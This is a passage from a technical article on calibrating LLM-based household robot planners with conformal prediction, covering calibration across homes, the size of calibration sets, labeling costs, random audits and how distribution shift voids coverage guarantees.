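| Method | Threshold for the 20-home set at 85% | Coverage in simulation, 10 groups of 2 | Coverage in simulation, 50 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per home | 18th of 20 drawn scores | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Double conformal | 400th of 400 | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| Pooling | 340th of 400 | 76.6% | 79.5% |
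| HCP | 357th of 400 | 85.5% | 81.3% |

With 50 groups, using one draw per group gave almost the same average coverage as HCP, but the coverage varied nearly twice as much from run to run. HCP looks like the best default for a robot because it uses every task, has a guarantee for any number of homes, and becomes less conservative as the number of homes grows.

HCP gives every home the same total weight, even if one supplied 1,000 tasks and another five. Its guarantee therefore applies to a task from a randomly chosen home. If the busiest homes are also the hardest for the planner, a robot fleet's success rate over all its tasks could be below 85%.

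### A robot calibrated on whole rooms

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) sampled whole environments to calibrate the vision system of a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting chairs. The system draws a box around each object it detects, and a box that is too small or in the wrong place can cause a collision.

Individual camera views would have been poor calibration examples for Dixit and colleagues. Views from one room are related, and the robot's route determines which views it gets. Calibration changes the boxes and therefore the route, so the robot would get views with a different distribution from the calibration views.

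They instead gave each room a single score. They simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, each with one to five chairs at random positions, and considered 2,000 robot configurations. A room's score is the smallest margin that must be added to every side of the predicted boxes for them to enclose all the visible chairs from every configuration. Because the score reflects the worst view, it doesn't depend on the robot's route. With ε = 0.15 and a calibration-conditional guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the threshold was about 0.75 metres.

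In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot calibrated on whole rooms had no collisions. A baseline that averaged errors over rooms and views had a margin of only about 5 centimetres and collided in 14% of rooms. Dixit and colleagues then tested both versions on a real robot in 30 chair layouts. The version calibrated on whole rooms was safe in 90% of trials, while the baseline collided in half.

The physical trials are encouraging, but they don't strictly test the 85% guarantee. The real layouts had four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated rooms had, so they came from a different distribution. Each new environment in this study is also only a new arrangement of chairs in a room of fixed size, while homes differ in many more ways.

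KnowNo scores each task by its worst step. A designer could similarly score each home by its worst task. With the 20-home set, using the 18th smallest of the 20 home scores as the threshold would cover all of the next 20 tasks in a new home with a probability of at least 18/21, but the robot would have to ask a lot of questions.

### Bad homes behind a good average

With homes, as with types of request, HCP and the ordinary formula control only the average coverage. Suppose that 90% of homes have 90% coverage and the other 10% have 40%. The average is

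0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

This meets the target exactly, yet in one home in ten the robot fails at most of its tasks.

A test with one task per home would show about 340 successes and 60 failures, with no sign that many of the failures came from the same kind of home. With 20 tasks per home, a home with 40% coverage would stand out because only about eight of its tasks would succeed. But a sample of 20 homes has a 12% chance of containing no such home.

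Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a stronger guarantee that limits how many homes can do badly. The designer chooses both a level of coverage within a home and a share of homes that should reach it, such as 85% of tasks in 90% of homes. With 20 tasks from each of 20 homes, the calculation has two steps:

1. In each home, take the 18th smallest of the 20 scores. This is the ordinary threshold for 85%.
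2. Sort the 20 home thresholds and take the 19th smallest, which is the ordinary choice for 90%.

In a new home with a batch of 20 tasks, the resulting threshold covers at least 85% of the batch with probability at least 90%. That probability is still an average over possible draws of the calibration homes. Duchi and colleagues found that methods of this kind can be too cautious, so they use a little information from the new environment to shrink the prediction sets.

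Sampling one task from each of 400 homes gives the most precise average, but it can't guarantee a limit on how many homes fall short, because a single score can't provide an 85% threshold within a home. Collecting several tasks from each of many homes is better when both matter.

Lee and colleagues propose a compromise that bounds the average squared error rate by ε², which penalises very high error rates. In the example with 10% bad homes, this average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.045, twice the permitted 0.0225. Their proof is for repeated measurements of the same input, but the idea seems to carry over to homes, since the probability that two independent tasks from one home both fail is the square of that home's error rate. The method needs far more than 20 homes at this target, however, because with 20 the threshold would be infinite.

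### Why no method can cover every home

Ideally, coverage would be 85% in every home. Duchi and colleagues show that exact coverage of this kind is impossible without further assumptions, although approximate versions can hold. Lee and colleagues cite similar results for coverage at every value of a continuous input.

For example, suppose a robot has five options, and someone claims that a method achieves 85% coverage in every home, using calibration tasks only from other homes and assuming nothing about how homes differ. In some homes, the scene and instruction may look ordinary but the user always means option C. These homes may be so rare that a sample of 400 calibration tasks almost never includes one from them. The calibration data, and therefore the prediction set, would then almost always be the same whether or not these homes exist. To achieve 85% coverage in such a home, the set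 must include C at least 85% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to rare homes where the user means A, B, D or E, so the set must contain at least 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 of the five options on average. The robot can't tell these homes from ordinary ones, so it would need equally large sets in every home. It acts without asking only when the set has one option, which leaves out four. Since the average number left out can't exceed 0.75, this could happen at most 19% of the time.

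One solution is to assume, for example, that every home belongs to one of a few recognisable types and that the calibration set contains plenty of each, but the designer then has to defend that assumption. The other is to collect labeled tasks in the home itself and give it a separate threshold. Twenty tasks from the home where the user always means C would show that the planner's confidence is misplaced there, which no number of tasks from other homes could do.

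## How many calibration tasks are needed

A planner with an 85% success target needs at least six calibration tasks to get a usable threshold. If the owner wants to use one set for every later task and accepts a 1% risk that its threshold will miss the target, the minimum rises to 29. Several published planners use 400, mostly because with a set near the minimum, the robot's success rate depends heavily on which tasks are in the set, or the robot asks too many questions.

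### Sizes in published studies

| Planner | Calibration tasks | How the set was used |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | 400 per experiment | One fixed set, calibration-conditional guarantee |
| Introspective Planning (Liang and colleagues) | 400 per task family | One fixed set, calibration-conditional guarantee |
| S-ATLAS (Wang and colleagues), main experiment | 30 | A new set for every test scenario, marginal guarantee |
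| S-ATLAS, comparison with a centralized planner | 20 | A new set for every test scenario, marginal guarantee |
| CoFineLLM (Wang and colleagues) | 400 | Threshold recomputed from the set during fine-tuning |

CoFineLLM lists 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration during fine-tuning and 400 for validation, but gives no separate size for the set used to compute the final threshold.

The number 400 looks more like a convention than a calculated figure. Ren and colleagues call the set "modest-sized", and Liang and colleagues kept KnowNo's settings to compare the two planners. KnowNo's published sampling program draws only 100 scenarios, so anyone who uses it unchanged gets a quarter as many as in the experiments.

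Introspective Planning also needs labeled tasks for its store of solved examples, but Liang and colleagues found that about 100 examples still gave satisfactory results. A designer with 500 labeled tasks could therefore put 100 in the store and keep 400 for calibration.

All these figures count whole tasks, so 30 missions for three robots over seven time steps give only 30 scores, even though someone must label 630 decisions.

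### The smallest set that gives a threshold

Under the marginal guarantee, the threshold is the score in place k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ of the sorted list. A list of N scores has no place beyond N, so the designer needs

(N + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ N, which rearranges to N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

The minimum number of calibration tasks is 6 for ε = 0.15 (rounded up from 5.67), 19 for ε = 0.05, and 99 for ε = 0.01.

The S-ATLAS paper and *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) each give an equivalent condition. The planner in the second paper uses formal logic to order sub-tasks and an LLM to plan each one. According to both papers, having too few tasks produces an empty prediction set. But an empty set never contains the correct action, so it can't satisfy a coverage guarantee. The valid choice is an infinite threshold, which lets every action pass and makes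 the robot ask at every step.

Software may use the highest available score when k is larger than N, which hides this problem. With four calibration tasks, the highest score gives coverage of only 4/5, or 80%, and a user who asked for 85% would get no warning.

Six tasks satisfy the marginal guarantee. The threshold is the highest of the six scores, and coverage is 6/7, or 85.7%, averaged over all the sets of six the designer might have collected. But coverage varies widely between sets. In about 12% of sets (0.7⁶), all six tasks come from the easiest 70% of tasks, so the threshold covers less than 70% of new tasks. About 6% of sets cover more than 99% of new tasks, and a robot calibrated on one of those would probably ask about nearly everything.

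### One set for many tasks

A robot's owner normally collects one calibration set and uses it for months. Before the owner collects the set, each future task has at least an 85% chance of being covered. But all later tasks share the threshold computed from that set, so the robot's long-run success rate depends on whether the threshold came out high or low.

S-ATLAS avoided this by using a new calibration set for every test scenario, but one run of its main experiment used 3,300 calibration missions for 110 scenarios, or 30 per scenario. Liang and colleagues point out that this could take too many resources. Labeling 30 tasks so that a robot can put away one can of Coke would be impractical.

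The calibration-conditional guarantee allows a small probability δ that the collected calibration set is misleading. Otherwise, the set gives coverage of at least 1 − ε for as long as the tasks come from the same distribution.

A task's percentile is the share of the scenario distribution with a lower score, and a threshold's coverage is its percentile. If the tasks are independent and no scores are tied, the percentiles of the N calibration tasks are N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The kth smallest follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. Its average is k/(N + 1), which is the marginal coverage.

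For the invented set of 19 scores with ε = 0.15, k is 17, so the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 3. The average coverage is exactly 85%, but coverage is below 85% for 44% of such sets and below 75% for 11%.

Ren and colleagues use a formula that they take from a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk. Except with probability δ,

coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋.

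The half-brackets mean rounding down, and Beta⁻¹ gives the value that a Beta-distributed quantity falls below with probability δ. The designer uses the error rate ε̂ to compute the threshold. This rate must be lower than the ε promised to the user, and the designer reduces it until the right-hand side reaches 1 − ε. The threshold is the v-th highest score.

An equivalent version uses the binomial distribution. The threshold is too low exactly when fewer than v of the N calibration tasks come from the hardest share ε of the task distribution. The number of such tasks is binomial, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses this form for teams of robots that carry loads or track targets. It assumes that mission scores are independent and identically distributed, so a designer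 shouldn't enter 400 tasks clustered by home as N = 400.

### The minimum for a fixed set

The highest score is the most cautious finite threshold. It is too low only if none of the N tasks comes from the hardest share ε, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. This must not exceed δ, so

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Cherenson and Panagou state the same condition as δ ≥ (1 − ε)^N.

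| Target | Marginal guarantee | Fixed set, δ = 0.05 | Fixed set, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6 | 19 | 29 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

Ren and colleagues plot KnowNo's performance in simulation for values of ε from 0.25 down to 0.01. If they used their usual 400 tasks and δ = 0.01 throughout, the calibration-conditional guarantee can't have applied at ε = 0.01, because it requires 459 tasks there (bottom row). The marginal guarantee could still have applied.

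S-ATLAS's calibration sets of 30 are large enough for a 95% marginal target. But if someone kept one set fixed and used its highest score as the threshold, there would be a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that coverage was below 95%.

The 19 invented scores are just enough for a fixed calibration set at 85% with δ = 0.05. The threshold must rise from the 17th score, 0.79, to the highest, 0.93, which lowers the confidence cut-off from 0.21 to 0.07. In the microwave scenario, the LLM gave a confidence of 0.08 to moving the plastic bowl to the recycling bin, so that option now joins the two microwave options. The robot would have asked for help anyway, but the extra option makes its question worse. In a scenario where the LLM gave 0.85 to the right action and 0.10 to a wrong one, the robot would have acted alone under the old threshold but would now ask for help.

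### KnowNo's 400 tasks

KnowNo uses N = 400 calibration tasks, δ = 0.01 and, in most experiments, ε = 0.15. On average, 60 of these tasks come from the hardest 15% of the distribution, but the number varies between calibration sets.

The probability of getting 43 or fewer is 0.84%, and the probability of getting 44 or fewer is 1.25%. Only the first is within the permitted 1%, so v = 44. The Beta formula agrees, giving 85.1% for v = 44 and 84.8% for v = 45. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.01, 357, 44) returns the first figure.)

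The threshold is therefore the 357th smallest score, compared with the 341st under the marginal guarantee. The corresponding error rate ε̂ is 44/401, or 0.1097. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage, the designer has to calibrate KnowNo as if the user had asked for about 89%. Using the 341st score would leave a 48% chance of coverage below 85%.

The same calculation for other set sizes gives:

| Calibration tasks | Place of threshold, marginal | Place of threshold, fixed set | Error rate to enter (ε̂) | Average coverage, fixed set |
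|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27th | 30th | 0.032 | 96.8% |
| 100 | 86th | 94th | 0.069 | 93.1% |
| 400 | 341st | 357th | 0.110 | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 851st | 877th | 0.124 | 87.6% |

With 100 tasks, average coverage is about eight percentage points above the target, and with 400 it is four points above. Halving the excess takes four times as many tasks, which is the usual square-root pattern. Reducing the excess to two points would take about 1,700 tasks.

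Published results don't clearly show the extra four points. KnowNo's planning success rate was 87% in the office kitchen and 84.5% when Liang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on their hazardous kitchen tasks. The second test had 200 tasks, so its result has a standard error of about two points, and the calibration set adds further variation. That rate is somewhat low for a planner that should average 89%, but one test of this size can't show that anything went wrong.

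### How a small set leads to more questions

With a small fixed calibration set, the designer has to calibrate for a higher target than the user requested, so the robot asks for help more often. None of the four studies in the table of set sizes measured this effect by varying the size of the calibration set, but all four varied the target, which shows roughly how much a higher target increases the robot's requests for help.

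With CoFineLLM's fine-tuned planner, the help rate rose steeply:

| Target used for calibration | Steps with a request for help | Missions finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Suppose a user of this planner wants an 85% guarantee from a fixed calibration set with δ = 0.01. With 400 calibration tasks, the threshold would be close to the one for a 90% target, so the robot would ask for help at around 4% of steps. With 100 tasks, it would ask at between 4.4% and 9.7% of steps. With 30, the threshold would be higher on average than the one for a 96% target, and the robot would probably finish fewer than four missions in ten without help. These estimates are rough, partly because thresholds from small sets vary a lot, and they concern one planner in a grid world, but the difference between 30 and 400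 tasks is large.

How much more help a planner needs at a higher target also depends on the LLM. When Wang and colleagues raised S-ATLAS's target from 90% to 95%, the share of decisions that needed help rose from 4.4% to 8.1% with GPT-3.5, from 8.9% to 15.6% with Llama 3-8b, and from 25% to 40% with Llama 2-7b.

These figures also suggest a limit to how much a larger calibration set can reduce the help rate. Replacing Llama 2-7b with GPT-3.5 cut the help rate at a 90% target by more than 20 percentage points. Even an infinite calibration set could not do that for Llama 2-7b at the same target, because it would only remove the safety margin. If a robot with 400 calibration tasks still asks for help too often, the designer should improve the planner before labeling more tasks.

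S-ATLAS's calibration sets of 30 tasks show that rounding can matter even under the marginal guarantee. At a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 scores, which gives an expected coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%, close to the measured 96.6%. At 90%, it selects the 28th score, and the expected coverage is 90.3%, well below the measured 94.6%. One possible reason is that S-ATLAS always includes the highest-confidence action in the prediction set, which adds some correct actions that the threshold alone would leave out.

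### Choosing a number

The guarantee requires a minimum number of calibration tasks, and how many more to add depends on the help rate. For a fixed calibration set with an 85% target and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 29 tasks. Starting with 100 is reasonable if labeling is slow, and 400 provide most of the benefit of calibration. Increasing the set from 400 to 1,000 lowers average coverage by only another 1.4 percentage points, which will rarely justify the hours of labeling.

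Near the minimum, a few extra tasks can make the planner worse. From 29 to 41 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest score, which tends to rise as tasks are added. Average coverage rises from 96.7% to 97.6%, so the robot asks for help more often. At 42 tasks, the second-highest score becomes allowable and average coverage falls to 95.3%, so a designer who can't collect that many might as well stop at 29.

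The designer must choose the number of calibration tasks before looking at the scores. Adding tasks until the threshold looks convenient selects a lucky set, and the probability δ no longer describes the risk.

Setting a separate threshold for each type of request also requires more tasks. KnowNo's kitchen has seven types, so 400 calibration tasks include about 57 of each. That is enough for a threshold per type at 85%, provided the robot can tell which type it is facing. The threshold would be the 55th of 57 scores, and average coverage within the type would be about 95% instead of 89%. The robot would generally ask more questions, but the guarantee would apply to each type, so the robot couldn't meet it while failing on every unsafe request. Each type would also have its own 1% risk of a bad calibration set. Keeping the combined risk at 1% would require a smaller δ for each type, and so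 more tasks.

Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to manage with a small calibration set. With 30 tasks, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.05 allows the second-highest score to be used as the threshold instead of the highest, which reduces average coverage from 96.8% to 93.5%. A one in twenty chance that coverage falls below 85% may be acceptable for a robot that tidies a living room, since the shortfall would usually be small.

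### More tasks from the wrong distribution

Adding more calibration tasks from the same distribution does not help if that distribution differs from the tasks the robot will face. As the calibration set grows, the threshold approaches the score that covers 85% of the tasks in the distribution the set was drawn from. If that score covers only 70% of the tasks in someone's home, the robot will still fail on the other 30%.

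A larger calibration set can make the failure more visible. Suppose scores above any high threshold are twice as common in the home as in the calibration distribution, and the designer uses the fixed-set thresholds for 85% coverage with δ = 0.01. With 30 tasks, the threshold misses an average of 3.2% of tasks from the calibration distribution and 6.5% in the home, so coverage in the home is still 93.5%. That coverage falls to 86.1% with 100 tasks, 78.1% with 400, and 70% with an unlimited number.

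The small set did better here only because its threshold was so cautious, and that caution would have made the robot ask unnecessary questions in every home. A designer who has 400 tasks from a template and doubts that they resemble real requests should therefore spend the next week labeling tasks from real homes.

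## Labeling calibration tasks and what it costs

A week of labeling is much longer than the hour and a half or so that Ren and colleagues took to label 400 single-step tasks. Their sampling program had already set what the imaginary user wanted in each task. In a real home, somebody has to find that out, which probably takes longer than marking the answer.

### Labeling one task

In one of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the user says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." Labeling it takes three steps:

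1. **Describe the scene.** The text lists the objects, the bins and two closed drawers, "a top one and a middle one". It should come from the same detector or simulator that the robot will use later.
2. **Run the planner.** KnowNo's LLM wrote four options: pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. The fifth was the usual "an option not listed here".
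3. **Mark the correct option,** using the goal.

Labeling is easy if the user wants the top drawer. If they want the other one, the labeler has to decide whether the LLM's "bottom drawer" matches what the scene description calls the middle drawer. A strict labeler would mark "not listed", while a lenient one would accept "bottom". Either rule can work if the labeler applies it to every task and the person who later answers the robot's questions follows it too.

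Another published task has a RedBull, a bottled tea and a bag of chips, and the user says, "I drank it already. Can you dispose of it?" Two of the options put a drink in the recycling bin, but only the one with the tea is marked correct. Somebody labeling from the words alone would have had to guess which drink the user meant.

### Several acceptable answers

When the user asks for "something to drink" and there are three drinks on the counter, the labeler marks all three as acceptable. The task's score is 1 minus the LLM's highest confidence in any acceptable option. If the LLM assigns 0.6 to the tea, 0.2 to the Pepsi and 0.1 to the RedBull, the score is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

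If the labeler overlooks the tea, the score rises to 0.8. Overlooking an acceptable option can only raise a score, and higher scores can only raise the threshold, so the robot may ask more questions but coverage doesn't suffer. Adding a wrong option to the acceptable ones can only lower a score, which may reduce coverage. A labeler who can't decide whether multigrain chips are a "healthy snack" should therefore leave them unmarked. (Ren and colleagues accepted them, along with an apple, but not the rice chips.)

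### Several steps

For a multi-step task, the labeler marks the correct first action, updates the scene description as if the robot had carried it out, and runs the planner again. The labeler repeats this until the task is finished, so each step's description assumes that all the earlier steps went right. S-ATLAS does the same by putting the history of correct decisions in every prompt.

As a result, the calibration set contains no examples of the planner recovering from a mistake. None are needed, because one wrong step already counts as a failed task.

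Labeling is more complicated when each step has several acceptable actions. A robot can sort three toys in six orders, and each order produces different scene descriptions along the way. Ren and colleagues label only one order, choosing at each step the acceptable action the LLM is most confident in, and Wang and colleagues use the same rule for S-ATLAS. The person who helps the robot also has to follow this rule. KnowNo lists the options in order of confidence, and the person should pick the first acceptable one, because picking another could lead to steps that the calibration scores don't represent.

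### When the planner changes

A new LLM or a reworded prompt usually produces new options, so the letter B may now stand for the Pepsi. Recomputing the scores takes only computer time, but somebody may have to mark the right answers in 400 new lists. In multi-step tasks, the scene descriptions can change too, because the new LLM may sort a different toy first.

Storing each task's goal instead of the letter of the correct option saves much of this work. KnowNo's sampling program keeps the environment, goal and instruction together. If the recorded goal is "Coke in the top drawer", anyone can mark which new options are correct without going back to the user. For goals built from a template, a short program could do the matching. For free-text goals, a person should at least check the tasks where the program finds no match or several. The record should also include every acceptable outcome,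 because the old and new LLMs may rank different outcomes highest.

A fixed list of actions avoids most relabeling. S-ATLAS chose from 28 decisions in its household tests, and CoFineLLM from six in its grid world. The fixed list let Wang and colleagues keep recomputing CoFineLLM's threshold from the same labeled missions while the model changed. But a request that requires an action outside the list has no correct label.

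### Hours and seconds

Ren and colleagues report about 1.5 hours of labeling in their single-step settings and about 4 hours for 400 multi-step tasks. At the same speed, smaller sets would take minutes:

| Calibration tasks | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 29 (minimum for a fixed set at 85%, δ = 0.01) | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 23 minutes | 1 hour |
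| 400 | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |

The multi-step task has three toys to sort. If each toy takes one step, the labeler spent 12 seconds per decision, about the same as in the single-step settings.

These times leave out several kinds of work:

- **Staging real scenes.** Nobody can arrange three objects on a counter, photograph them and mark the answer in 13.5 seconds. If staging took two minutes per scene, 400 scenes would add more than 13 hours.
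- **Learning what the user wants.** If a resident spent 30 seconds explaining each request, 400 requests would take over three hours of their time.
- **Preparing and checking.** Somebody has to write the requests and the labeling rules, and a second labeler would double the hours in the table.

Long missions take more time to label. Wang and colleagues say they computed S-ATLAS's correct plans "manually", and they also checked the test plans by hand. At 36 seconds each, a low estimate for a team of 15 robots, labeling the 3,300 calibration missions in one run of their main experiment would take 33 hours. New labels for all 50 runs would have taken 1,650 hours, so they presumably reused many plans or found a way to write them in bulk.

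### Labels from software

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a search algorithm or a symbolic planner (software that plans from explicit rules about what each action does) can find a correct plan without a person. The algorithm or planner may return only one of several good plans, which raises some scores and makes the robot ask extra questions. Wrong rules are more dangerous, because a simulator that treats all bowls as microwave-safe will label a plan to microwave a metal bowl as correct. The simulator also can't determine what a user wants, so the designer still has to supply the goal.

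An LLM can label requests in everyday language, but its mistakes will probably resemble the planner's. If both models tend to choose the top drawer, the labeling model will label it correct even when the user wanted the other drawer. The task then gets a low score when it should get a high one.

Wrong labels on 5% of the calibration tasks can lower average coverage by at most about five percentage points, and by that much only if every wrong label makes a high score look low. For example, with 400 calibration tasks and an 85% target, the threshold is the 341st smallest score. If 20 labels are wrong, at least 321 of the tasks still have true scores at or below the threshold, so average coverage is at least 321/401, or 80%.

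If a person checks 59 machine labels drawn at random and finds them all correct, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The designer can then calibrate for 90% and promise 85%, which leaves five points for label errors. At KnowNo's single-step speed, the check takes 13 minutes instead of an hour and a half, although the higher target makes the robot ask for help more often.

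### Getting by with fewer labels

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses labels from many similar prediction problems to calibrate a new one. For a robot, each problem could be a home. The method uses some of the old problems to learn to predict a threshold from a few examples. It then tests these predictions on other old problems and adds the smallest correction that raises average coverage to the target, counting coverage on the new problem as zero.

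In one experiment, a model sorted images into ten classes it hadn't seen in training, with 16 labeled examples per class. At a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten classes every time, because a separate threshold for each class needs at least 19 examples. The new method returned 3.8 classes on average. At an 80% target, where 16 examples are enough for an ordinary threshold, the gap was smaller, with the new method averaging 1.9 classes and ordinary conformal prediction 2.4.

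This would reduce labeling in the new home, but each of the other homes would need far more than 16 labeled tasks. As with HCP, the new home has to be exchangeable with the others, and the guarantee holds only on average over homes.

Unlabeled tasks are even easier to collect, because a robot's log is full of them. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) describes SemiCP, a method that estimates a score for each unlabeled example without the correct answer, then pools these estimates with the scores from labeled examples. The paper proves valid coverage, assuming that labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution. Estimating scores would be hard for a robot's tasks, because the log may not show which drawer a resident meant.

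Prediction-powered calibration instead uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. Suppose 88% of the scores from 2,000 machine-labeled tasks fall below some cut-off. A person has also labeled 100 of these tasks, and on those, 87% of scores fall below the cut-off with the machine labels and 84% with the human labels. Subtracting this 3-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 88 − 3 = 85%, so this cut-off could serve as the threshold.

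The saving depends on how often the two kinds of label put a score on different sides of the cut-off. If they disagree on 4% of tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the 100 human labels alone. Matching that precision with only human labels would take about 275 of them. The simple version described here is approximate and loses the exact guarantee that comes from ranking exchangeable scores.

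### Answers to the robot's questions

Each time a person answers a robot's request for help, the answer labels that task with no extra work. These labels come only from tasks where the planner was uncertain, because nobody says what the correct action was when the robot acts alone. They are therefore a poor basis for computing the next threshold.

Take two invented robots that each do 1,000 single-step tasks with an 85% target. Both act alone on 600 tasks and ask for help on 400:

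| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when acting alone | 450 of 600 | 594 of 600 |
| Correct option offered when asking | 380 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Coverage according to the answers | 95% | 80% |
| Actual coverage | 83% | 91.4% |

Robot A misses its target, mostly through confident mistakes that never appear among the answers. Recalibrating on the answers alone would lower its threshold, so it would ask less. Robot B exceeds its target, but the same procedure would raise its threshold, so it would ask more. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how often the robot is confidently wrong, which can't be measured from the answers.

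Even when users answer, the feedback can be incomplete. If a user stops the robot because none of the options is right, the log records that the score was above the threshold but not by how much. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study this kind of feedback in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*. Their example is a document search in which the user can point to the right document only if it is in the results. Their method assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption. A household robot gets even less feedback, because users may not comment on its confident actions at all.

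### Random audits

The remedy is to also ask about a random sample of the confident actions. If Robot A audits 10% of them, it asks about roughly 60 of the 600 and finds about 15 mistakes. Each audited action represents ten, so the estimate is 150 mistakes, which leaves 450 correct. Estimated coverage is then (450 + 380)/1,000, or 83%, with a standard error of a little over three percentage points. The audits raise the help rate from 40% to 46%.

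Most audits need only a yes or no from a person. When the prediction set contains one action, it is the action with the highest confidence, so a "yes" gives the exact score even if other actions were also acceptable. After a "no", the person has to say what the robot should have done.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, used the same weighting on a robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. A person took control when the robot was uncertain, and the interface also requested control at random 20% of the time. After each observed action, the software updated its threshold:

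new threshold = old threshold + (γ/p) × (miss − ε)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person's action was outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, γ is the step size, and p is the probability of observing the person's action at that moment. If p is 0.2, the update is five times as large as if the person always responded, which makes up for the four in five actions that go unobserved.

Large updates also make the threshold less stable. In a test on stock prices where the software received only 10% of the true values, dividing by p made the prediction ranges much wider when the step size was large. The coverage guarantee applies over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot deployments are finite.

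A simpler design keeps the threshold fixed and chooses which tasks to label before the planner runs. The software selects each task for labeling with probability 10%, whether or not the robot would have asked for help. The selected tasks are a random sample of everything the robot does, so if tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the ordinary threshold formula applies. Answers to the robot's help requests on other tasks stay out of the calibration set. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a finite-time coverage guarantee for a similar arrangement, in which labels arrive with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the prediction. That guarantee holds even when the data follow no fixed distribution.

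The software should make this choice once per task, not once per step, because a multi-step score needs a label at every step. With a separate 10% chance at each of three steps, only one task in 1,000 would get all three labels by chance.

Auditing produces labels slowly in a single home. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and audits 10% of them collects two labels a day, so it needs about two weeks to reach 29 labels and more than six months to reach 400. An owner who wants a guarantee from the start has to label the first set in a separate session.

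## Which deployment changes void the guarantee

An owner may label 400 tasks in one session and keep the resulting threshold for years, during which the robot may move to a new home, serve new people and get a new LLM. Each of these changes can cause a distribution shift, meaning that the tasks the robot meets in use follow a different distribution from the calibration tasks. The success rate may stay the same, but any shift voids the proof of coverage because new tasks are no longer exchangeable with the calibration tasks.

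After calibration the threshold is fixed, so coverage is the share of new tasks that score at or below it. Coverage falls only if a shift makes scores above the threshold more common. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method. The loss of coverage depends on how much the shift changes the scores, however different the new prompts look.

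In the microwave case, the threshold of 0.79 means that the prediction set includes any action with a confidence of at least 0.21. If new wording lowers the LLM's confidence in the right action from 0.90 to 0.40, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.60, but the action stays in the set and coverage doesn't change. The robot may ask for help more often, because a wrong action may now enter the set too. A much smaller drop, from 0.25 to 0.15, removes the right action from the set, and the task fails.

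This makes the help rate a poor warning sign. A robot may ask for help more often while succeeding as often as before, or ask less often while making confident mistakes.

### The same requests in new proportions

The simplest harmful shift changes only how often each kind of request comes up. Suppose that, under a given threshold, plain requests fail 5% of the time and ambiguous ones 55%. If 80% of the calibration distribution is plain and 20% ambiguous, the failure rate is

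0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15,

which meets an 85% target exactly. In a home where half the requests are ambiguous, it is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.30.

The failure rate has doubled, although neither kind of request has changed. An engineer who tested the two kinds separately would get the same 5% and 55% as before and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of ambiguous requests raises the failure rate by five points. A home with only 10% ambiguous requests would have a failure rate of 10%.

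The higher threshold of a calibration-conditional guarantee provides some protection against a shift. With 400 calibration tasks, it lowers the average failure rate to about 11%, which in this example could mean 3% for plain requests and 43% for ambiguous ones. The share of ambiguous requests could then rise from 20% to 30% before the failure rate passed 15%. But this margin is meant to cover an unlucky calibration set, so an owner can't count on it to cover a shift as well.

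### A limit on the loss

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives limits on how much a shift can reduce coverage. It measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, the probability that the request is ambiguous is 20% in one distribution and 50% in the other. No other event differs by more, so the distance is 0.3.

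"The score passes the threshold" is also an event, so its probability can't differ between the two distributions by more than the distance. This gives

coverage in use ≥ (1 − ε) − distance.

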